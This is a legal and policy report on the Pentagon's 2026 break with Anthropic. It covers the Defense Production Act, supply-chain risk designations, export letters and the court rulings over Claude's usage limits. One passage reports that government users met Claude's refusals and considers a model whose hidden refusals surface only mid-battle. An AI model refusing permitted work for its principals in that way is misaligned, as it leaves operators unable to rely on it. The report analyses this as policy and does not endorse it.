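In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Of its initial partners for GenAI.mil, only Anthropic also had models in classified workflows, and in February 2026 Claude was still the only model available in the military's classified systems. The copy of o3 at Los Alamos served the Energy Department's laboratories, not the military.

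Anthropic's models reached classified networks early, through Palantir, before its competitors had settled terms. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in February that classified work would require a new or modified agreement. xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms at every level of classification. SpaceX bought xAI that month, so the Pentagon's later announcements name SpaceX as the owner of Grok.

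OpenAI and SpaceX already had deployments within the department when it announced its classified agreements on 1 May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). News of Google's agreement had come out earlier that week. The other companies on the list were Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection (a start-up that Nvidia backs) and Oracle, which the department added a few hours later.

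The eight companies don't necessarily supply eight frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are included at least partly because they own the data centres. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had deliberately mixed infrastructure companies with makers of proprietary and open-source models. For the open models, which Nvidia and Reflection are likely to supply, it hardly matters who holds the weights. Anyone can download them, so the Pentagon can install its own copy without taking any control away from the developer.

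The announcement was also only weak evidence that the models were running. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were under contract while others were still finalising the details. The department gave no starting dates and didn't disclose what it was paying, if anything.

Replacing Claude took most of the year. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September Michael estimated that the transition was about 90 per cent done. Maven's transition had finished months earlier, and its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said they liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far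 faster than both, though he was hardly a neutral judge after months of public dispute with Anthropic.

The Pentagon had planned to remove all of Anthropic's products by the end of August. The work took longer because Claude was part of so many systems, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of BBC reporting. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using the products, and its Spanish-language service carried the story in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). By then, a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

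About a week later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). In 2024, Sankar had said Palantir was proud to be the first to bring Claude into classified environments. Palantir sells the platform on which the switch took place, so it has an incentive to describe its suppliers as interchangeable.

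As of October 2026, officials have directly confirmed that ChatGPT and Grok are in use in Maven. Google has an agreement for classified networks, and the Korean summary lists it among the companies with which the Pentagon expanded its work, but neither fact establishes that Gemini is in regular classified use.

In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA was using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities that wasn't yet public, despite the administration's attempt to ban the company from government work. A later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, but allows limited waivers for pressing needs. Breaking Defense connected the waivers to the NSA's use of Mythos.

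The public doesn't know who holds the weights of Mythos, the Anthropic model that the NSA uses, or whether it runs on a classified network. The agency could search published software for security holes through Anthropic's commercial systems without involving secret data. If it wanted to use Mythos against a foreign government's network, it would have strong reasons to keep the requests on its own machines.

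The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the October reports that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products should in principle cover the NSA's use of Mythos. The agency may have stopped with the rest of the department, or the waiver may have let it continue. It couldn't readily switch to ChatGPT, at least at first, because OpenAI's agreement of February and March excluded the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies unless they negotiated a new one.

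## Which legal powers could compel a developer that says no?

If Osprey's maker refuses to put its model on a classified network, only the Defense Production Act might force it to. The government's authority to use the Act this way is unsettled, because no administration is publicly known to have used the Act to obtain an AI model.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

President Truman signed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain. Title I covers compulsory orders, Title III covers loans and subsidies, and Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to demand information. The government could use Titles I and VII against a developer that says no.

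The president can use Title I without declaring an emergency. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, he may give a contract priority whenever he considers that "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can then require anyone he finds capable of doing the work to accept the order.

Presidents have delegated this power to the departments. For most industrial products, the rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that also handles export controls. An official sends the supplier a purchase order with a rating, either DO for ordinary priority or DX for the highest. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), the supplier must normally accept a rated order and fill it ahead of unrated ones, on the same terms it gives comparable customers. Under that 2019 version, the supplier had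 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, or as little as six hours in some emergencies. CustomsMobile, a site that reprints the regulations, lists amendments from July 2024, so the current deadlines may differ.

Suppose Osprey's maker doesn't have enough chips to meet demand, and a bank is waiting for capacity. A rated order from the Pentagon goes ahead of the bank's. The maker still gets its usual price, and the Defense Production Act protects it if the bank sues over the delay. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), describes this kind of priority as well established and regularly used, including for software.

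A developer that doesn't want to sell at all would rely on the regulation's grounds for rejecting an order. It may refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and it may refuse to supply an item it doesn't supply to anyone. Neither ground applies if the Pentagon orders the ordinary hosted version of Osprey on the usual terms. If the Pentagon orders a copy of the weights, Osprey's developer can argue that it has never supplied one. OpenAI would find that harder to argue because it delivered o3 to Los Alamos.

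A developer ordered to supply a reduced-safeguard version could invoke another rule, which lets a company refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in two years. If the company has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of its production that it sold, whichever is greater. CAISI isn't known to pay for the reduced-safeguard models it tests, so a developer could argue that it had lent the model rather than sold it. If that argument failed, sharing the model with CAISI would have weakened the developer's right to refuse a Pentagon order.

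All of these grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can override them. The dispute would then be about how far the statute's authority extends.

### An existing product or a new one

Title I also contains a broader power, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. During the Korean War the government used it to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires companies to accept and comply with every allocation order, with limited exceptions. But Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, who found that the government has barely used the power since that war.

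The president can use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise badly disrupt the market. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute ties them to control of the civilian market. An order to supply Osprey to the Pentagon alone would probably not need them.

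Rozenshtein argues that the government's chances depend on what it demands. It might demand an existing product on new terms, such as the same Claude model without the contract clauses that rule out some military uses. Or it might demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks.

If the government demanded a change of terms, both sides would have a reasonable case. The government can point out that the model's weights and capabilities stay the same, and that the allocation power expressly covers conditions. The developer can reply that its usage rules are part of the service, and that it offers no one a version without them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein suspects that the breadth of the allocation language favours the government.

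Forced retraining is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have interpreted the Act as allowing the government to make a company supply things it doesn't ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to state that power clearly in the law, and it didn't. Courts have also become more sceptical of broad powers based on vague wording. The Supreme Court used this reasoning, known as the major questions doctrine, against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which might cover retraining.

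The closest precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused the request in one case. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general statute that fills gaps in court procedure. The government would start from a stronger position against an AI developer because the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. A developer could also argue that forcing it to train different values into a model violates its right to free speech by compelling it to express those values. The courts haven't settled whether training decisions count as speech.

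The distinction between terms and retraining matters less if the government can demand the weights. A copy of Osprey's weights is arguably the existing product, delivered differently. Once the Pentagon has the copy, its own engineers or a contractor can train the refusals out without compelling the maker to do it. A lawyer for the maker would therefore probably fight hardest against the demand for the weights. The strongest argument would be that a company selling a model's answers over a network has never sold the model itself.

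The government might also send its order to a cloud provider, which may already have Osprey's weights on its servers. Title I applies to anyone capable of performing the order. Whether a provider is "capable" of supplying a model that it stores for a customer would be a new question, and if the developer holds the encryption keys, the provider may be unable to do so in practice.

Title I excludes contracts of employment. An order could require the company to retrain Osprey, but it couldn't stop the engineers who know how to do it from resigning.

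Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would care about the prison term. Bullock expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. If the order is for model weights, even a few days may be too long, because although a court can order the Pentagon to delete its copy, the company would have trouble checking that it had.

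Experts disagree about who would win. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt, doesn't expect the government to win, according to Grantham-Philips's Associated Press article *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Dodge said nobody had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Past uses include speeding up baby formula production in 2022 and keeping electricity and gas flowing to California utilities during an energy crisis. The companies in those cases already made the product, which supports Dodge's view on retraining. The cases are weaker evidence about changing terms of service, because the allocation power was barely used in any of them.

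### Seizure and information demands

The original Act also had a Title II, which let the government requisition property and could have helped an official obtain weights from an unwilling company. Congress let the title expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and repealed it in 2009 along with three other defunct titles, according to the U.S. Code (2023). A president would struggle to seize a model without such a law. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from taking over the country's steel mills in wartime because Congress hadn't authorised it.

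Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where this helps to administer the Act. President Biden relied on it in October 2023 for Executive Order 14110, which required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, who held the weights and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

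The order required companies to report on the weights but not to hand them over. Republicans criticised even this as overreach, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The government's only known use of the Act on AI developers gave it less access than CAISI now gets by asking, since CAISI can run the models itself. But a reporting duty also applies to companies that don't want to take part. A later president could restore the duty with a new order, without going to Congress, as long as the Act is in force.

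The government has a stronger legal basis for demanding information than for compelling supply. A developer could object that a question had nothing to do with administering the Act, or that the answer would expose trade secrets, but it could hardly argue that the government was asking for a new product. However, the government learns only what the company already knows. If Osprey's maker has never tested whether the model can break into a power station, a demand for test results won't show whether it can.

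### Renewals in 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recently Congress has done so a few months at a time. The Act lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived it in November through 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September.

The latest extension is part of a stopgap spending law that was enacted on 2 September (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). It moves the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 and changes nothing else in the Act (Congressional Record, 2026). The government's strongest power over a reluctant developer was therefore days from expiring in early December.

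A lapse would limit the power without ending it. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies couldn't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. They could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that were already rated and let the agency order more as needed. It isn't public whether any Pentagon contract with an AI developer carries a rating. The provisions that don't expire, such as those on voluntary agreements and on reviewing foreign takeovers, don't include a power to compel supply.

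A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would extend the law to September 2031 and limit Title I to addressing a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August it had no companion bill in the Senate. The new condition would give a developer an argument to make in court but not much protection, since a president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation. Officials would have to connect the demand for Osprey to an emergency, and one about foreign cyberattacks might well be enough.

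### Supply-chain risk designations

Two statutes let officials exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. Congress was mostly worried about tampering, such as a foreign manufacturer hiding spyware in a router.

The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, belongs to the Pentagon and the military services. It covers "national security systems", such as those for intelligence, weapons and the command of troops, but not those for routine administration like payroll. It requires a risk that "an adversary" could sabotage or subvert the system. Senior purchasing and technology officials make a joint recommendation, based on an intelligence assessment. The secretary then determines in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notifies Congress.

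All of this happens inside the government, so it can be quick, and the statute doesn't require officials to hear from the company first. The secretary can also withhold the reasons, which rules out a bid protest, the usual way of challenging a purchasing decision. The company can still bring constitutional claims in an ordinary federal court.

The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is available to every federal agency and covers information technology in general, including office software. It also defines the risk more broadly, as coming from "any person" rather than only an adversary. But it gives the supplier more procedural protection. The agency must normally notify the supplier and allow 30 days for a reply, although it can act first if it finds an urgent national security interest. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

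Both statutes reach the company's other customers through subcontracts. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Osprey to write code for a missile guidance system and to plan its airliner production. Under section 3252, the Pentagon can direct it to keep Osprey out of the missile contract, but not out of the airliner work. Using Osprey only for the airliners would take separate accounts, training and checks, and a mistake could endanger the missile contract. The aircraft maker may well drop Osprey altogether.

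A designation under section 4713 can affect more of this business, because it may apply to a whole class of purchases and to ordinary software. But each agency decides for itself. A government-wide ban requires either many agencies to reach the same conclusion or a separate process in which an interagency council recommends an exclusion order. A bank or hospital with no federal contracts can ignore both statutes, though its lawyers may still ask why the Pentagon considers its supplier dangerous.

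The designation's legal weakness is that a disagreement over terms doesn't closely resemble sabotage, since a developer that openly refuses to allow certain uses isn't hiding anything in the model. The government can argue that a supplier able to alter or restrict a model during a military operation is a risk whatever its motives, and a federal appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The designation would also be hard to reconcile with a Defense Production Act order, because the government would be excluding Osprey as a danger to military systems while forcing its maker to supply it on the grounds that the military can't do without it.

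### Is-informed letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security normally publishes a rule listing the goods or technologies that need an export licence, but it can also impose the requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Once officials have informed the company that a certain export needs a licence, making that export without one is an offence.

The bureau can send the letter without a public rulemaking because existing rules let it notify a company individually when it sees a risk, for example that a product will reach a foreign military intelligence service or a weapons programme. Congress also exempted export control decisions from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments. Officials can give the notice orally, as long as they confirm it in writing within two working days.

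Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government doesn't publish the letters, and they often come before a broader public rule. They can be expensive for companies. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that a new licence requirement on its H20 chip would lead to charges of up to $5.5 billion.

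A letter about an AI model can restrict much more than foreign sales. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If a letter names Osprey, the maker may have to lock out its customers in Canada and its Canadian engineers in California the same day. If it can't tell foreign users from American ones, it may have to switch Osprey off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic did this in June 2026 after Commerce sent it a letter about two of its models.

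The company can apply for a licence or ask the department to narrow the letter. A serious violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so few executives would ignore the letter. Going to court is difficult because Congress exempted these decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. The company could mainly argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer has sued on the first ground.

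A letter has the strongest legal basis when something clearly leaves the country, such as a chip or a file of weights. The basis is weaker for hosted access because, as Mayer Brown notes, Commerce had long treated remote use of software as something other than an export.

A letter could stop Osprey's maker from selling a copy of the weights in London, but it couldn't force the company to give one to the Pentagon. Using a letter to punish a refusal would also hurt American allies and any federal contractor with foreign staff, because it would lock out foreign users.

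### Contracts and other federal business

An agency can put pressure on a developer without using a special statute. Most federal contracts allow the government to terminate them for its own convenience. The supplier is then paid for completed work and some of the cost of winding down, but usually not for the profit it expected. An agency can also let a contract run out, or write a condition into the next one that it knows the developer won't accept.

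The government can terminate a contract within days, without finding that the company is dangerous. Courts rarely overturn a termination unless the company can show bad faith or an abuse of discretion. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from termination in retaliation for their speech. But the company has to prove that motive, and it will have little evidence if officials have said nothing in public.

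The threat is stronger against companies that also sell other things to the government. A leading developer could probably survive losing one of the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts. But SpaceX, which owns xAI, also launches satellites for the Pentagon, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell cloud services across the government. For these companies, a dispute over a model could put much larger contracts at risk, even if nobody mentions them.

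### The powers compared

The government could plausibly obtain a model's weights only under the first two powers in the table, and both depend on untested readings of Title I. It can use a Title VII demand to obtain information about a model. The remaining powers let it punish a refusal or block sales.

| Power | Trigger | What it could obtain | Speed | Cost to the company | Review and main weakness |
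|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title I priority order | President or delegate considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence | Existing products; weights only if they count as one | Days to weeks; hours in some emergencies | Delays to other customers; prison or a fine for wilful refusal | Federal court; company may say it doesn't supply the item |
| Title I allocation order | Same; extra findings needed to control the civilian market | Services on the government's conditions; perhaps weights | Set by the order | Loss of control over terms; same penalties | Federal court; barely used since the Korean War |
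| Title VII information demand | Information needed to administer the Act | Reports, records and test results | Set by the demand | Staff time; exposure of trade secrets | Federal court; yields only what the company knows |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Risk that an adversary will subvert a national security system | Nothing | Potentially days | Loss of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts on those systems | Federal court, but secrecy can bar bid protests; poor fit with a dispute over terms |
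| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Risk that any person will manipulate federal information technology | Nothing | 30 days' notice, or at once if urgent | Loss of sales to the agency and its contractors | Appeals court in Washington; same poor fit |
| Is-informed letter | Risk of diversion to certain foreign military or weapons uses | Nothing | At once | Loss of foreign users and staff access, possibly all sales | Limited court review; doubtful for hosted access |
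| Contract termination | Government's convenience | Nothing beyond what the contract already provides | Days | Loss of the contract, perhaps of other federal business | Bad faith or retaliation, both hard to prove |

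## How did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic change contract terms?

In 2025, Anthropic could still sell Claude to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out two kinds of use, even if they were lawful. By mid-2026, the Pentagon insisted that AI contracts permit any lawful use. President Trump had also told national security agencies to make sure no supplier could switch off or quietly alter a system they depended on. In between, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk twice, under different statutes. One federal court struck down the first designation as unconstitutional, and another upheld the second.

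### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the account of the negotiations that Anthropic gave in a court petition. By that account, from March 2025 a usage policy for government customers restricted mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those two.

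Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he thought current models weren't reliable enough to run them, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

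Anthropic objected to mass surveillance even where the law allowed it. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. No team of analysts could read them all, but a model could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Amodei argued that this was legal only because the law hadn't caught up with AI. A promise to use Claude lawfully would therefore not have prevented the surveillance that worried Anthropic.

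The Pentagon's practical complaint was that the limits left too many grey areas to operate under, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. Suppose a warship uses Osprey, the hypothetical model from earlier, to shoot down missiles that arrive seconds apart. A sailor switches the system on but has no time to approve each shot. Or suppose an analyst has Osprey search a million Americans' purchased phone records for one foreign spy. People could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic's limits would forbid either use, and a commander wouldn't want to wait for the developer's opinion.

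Officials also objected in principle. *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company's AI tech*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that one official argued that the Pentagon issued only lawful orders and was itself responsible for using the tools legally. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly compared Claude to a Boeing aircraft, since Boeing has no say in how the military uses the planes it buys.

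The Boeing comparison works better against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit. An aircraft maker can't veto a bombing raid, but it does specify the loads and speeds its plane can take, and Amodei's point about unreliable targeting was a similar warning. Anthropic went further, though, and wanted the contract to forbid the use. With the surveillance limit, Anthropic was asking for a say over government conduct that might be entirely legal, and Claude's reliability had little to do with it. The comparison also ignores that a developer replaces its model every few months, whereas a plane stays much as Boeing built it. That difference later became central to the Pentagon's case in court.

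### The ultimatum of 24 February

In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Officials were demanding the same standard from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In February, a senior official told Axios that cutting Anthropic out would be painful and that the Pentagon would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

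Losing the contract, worth at most $200 million, would have been a small loss for Anthropic, which had annual revenue of about $14 billion. A supply-chain risk designation could cost it far more, because companies that work for the Pentagon might have to certify that they didn't use Claude. Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten biggest US companies were customers.

Hegseth, the deputy secretary, two under secretaries and the Pentagon's top lawyer met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*.

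Reports differed on what the Pentagon would use the Act for. A senior official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the military's needs, without any safeguards. The Associated Press's sources described the milder aim of gaining more authority to use Anthropic's products, whether or not the company approved. The first aim would probably have meant forcing Anthropic to retrain its model, and the government has a weaker legal case for that.

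Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Anthropic had limited bargaining power because Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept all lawful uses of their models. But Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems. Before the meeting, a defence official told Axios that the Pentagon was talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

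Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic could not in good conscience remove the two limits, but would help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a risk and the other that Claude was essential.

The objection is weaker because Hegseth presented the two powers as alternatives. It would be very strong if the Pentagon had used both at once. A supplier can also be a risk precisely because the customer can't do without it. For example, a hospital with only one source of electricity has good reason to worry about that source and look for a second.

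The Pentagon's later conduct is harder to defend. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon had skipped the usual advance notice on the grounds that the risk was urgent, yet expected to keep using Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Officials could reply that removing a model from military systems overnight, during a war, would also be dangerous. That would explain the delay, but keeping Claude in use still suggests that they didn't expect it to fail at any moment.

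### Two designations

On 27 February, the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth announced on social media that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work the same day. Officials aren't known to have invoked the Defense Production Act.

Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. The Pentagon made two separate designations, one under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and one under the broader 41 U.S.C. 4713. This difference, which Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, matters for understanding the rulings.

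Hegseth's announcement reached much further than either statute. It banned all defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter he received was much narrower and affected only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

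In court, the Justice Department largely agreed with Amodei about section 3252. Its lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for other work, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to.

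The broader announcement may already have done some damage by then, since nervous customers may not wait for government lawyers to explain the details. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic made these estimates while asking for urgent relief, so the actual losses may have been smaller.

### The California ruling on section 3252

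Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge to the section 3252 designation and the wider orders in a trial court in San Francisco.

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that barred agencies from carrying out the measures while the case continued. The government appealed in April. On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and set aside the section 3252 designation.

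Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond before acting. Law & Crime quoted her as writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. She described the government's evidentiary record as "slim".

Some of the evidence of a retaliatory motive came from officials' own statements. Hegseth had publicly criticised Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", "defective altruism" and "ideology". A contracting dispute doesn't usually require such language, and a court looking for retaliation will consider it.

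Lin rejected some of Anthropic's claims, including that the government had exceeded its authority under the separation of powers. She also denied some claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*. The ruling stopped officials from enforcing the ban but did not require any agency to buy Claude again.

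### The appeals court ruling on section 4713

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was less receptive. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

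Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority that upheld the designation on 25 September. Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Trump appointed both judges, and President Biden appointed Lin. But the rulings didn't divide strictly by party, because the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee.

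Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that manipulation required no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

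The majority relied on how Anthropic trains Claude. The company teaches the model to follow a written constitution, a set of principles on matters such as privacy and avoiding harm, and to refuse certain tasks. Government users had encountered such refusals more than once. These refusals don't necessarily contradict Amodei's statement that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two contractual limits had never held up the military's use of Claude, because Claude can refuse requests for reasons unrelated to surveillance or autonomous weapons.

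The court also considered the argument over the capture of Venezuela's president. Under Secretary Emil Michael had written that an Anthropic executive's questions about the operation raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but it had itself submitted press reports to the court that described the company raising concerns with Palantir.

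Anthropic's main factual defence was that it had no back door or kill switch and could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was on a classified system. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon then changed its argument and said its "true concern" was that the company could modify each new version before delivery. The majority accepted that concern. It wrote that the Pentagon couldn't be expected to use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", so a developer would keep its influence through every update.

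This is a reasonable worry. If the Pentagon tests a new version of Osprey before installing it, it will probably notice if the model refuses to plan military operations at all. It is much less likely to notice a refusal that appears only in an unusual situation, which may first arise during a battle.

But the worry applies to every AI developer, because any of them could train its next model to refuse some requests. A company that signs an any-lawful-use clause could still do this, and its signature is at best evidence that it won't. On the majority's reading, the statute could therefore apply to almost any AI supplier. In practice, the supplier's protection is that the secretary must find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

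That second requirement was fairly easy to meet. Anthropic's critics in the Pentagon could have considered a narrower exclusion, such as one covering only weapons systems, but the majority thought Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and uncertainty of studying every way that every contractor might use Claude.

Henderson would have read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. Sabotage and malicious functions involve deception, so she concluded that the statute covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

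Henderson's reading fits Congress's original worry about tampering, while the majority's fits the broad phrases "any person" and "otherwise manipulate". Neither reading is absurd, but Henderson's leaves much more room to negotiate a contract.

The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic had answered them, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June, so the judges concluded that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. That is a little hard on Anthropic, since Hegseth was less likely to change his mind after announcing his decision publicly.

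### Can both rulings be right?

The two courts were interpreting different statutes, so their rulings on what counts as a risk are compatible. Anthropic could be a risk under a law about any person manipulating a product but not under section 3252, which is about sabotage by an adversary. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that narrower definition.

The First Amendment findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Officials may have had different motives for the two measures, since telling every defence contractor to end all business with Anthropic looks more like punishment than keeping Claude off the Pentagon's own systems does. But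 the same secretary took both measures within about a week, in the same dispute, so the motives were probably not entirely separate.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling currently matters more for contract terms because the section 4713 designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon, while section 3252 no longer blocks Anthropic. A developer deciding whether to refuse a clause has to assume that it could be excluded as well as lose the contract.

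On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also complained that an American supplier now had "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".

The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the full court could rehear the case without reversing the ruling.

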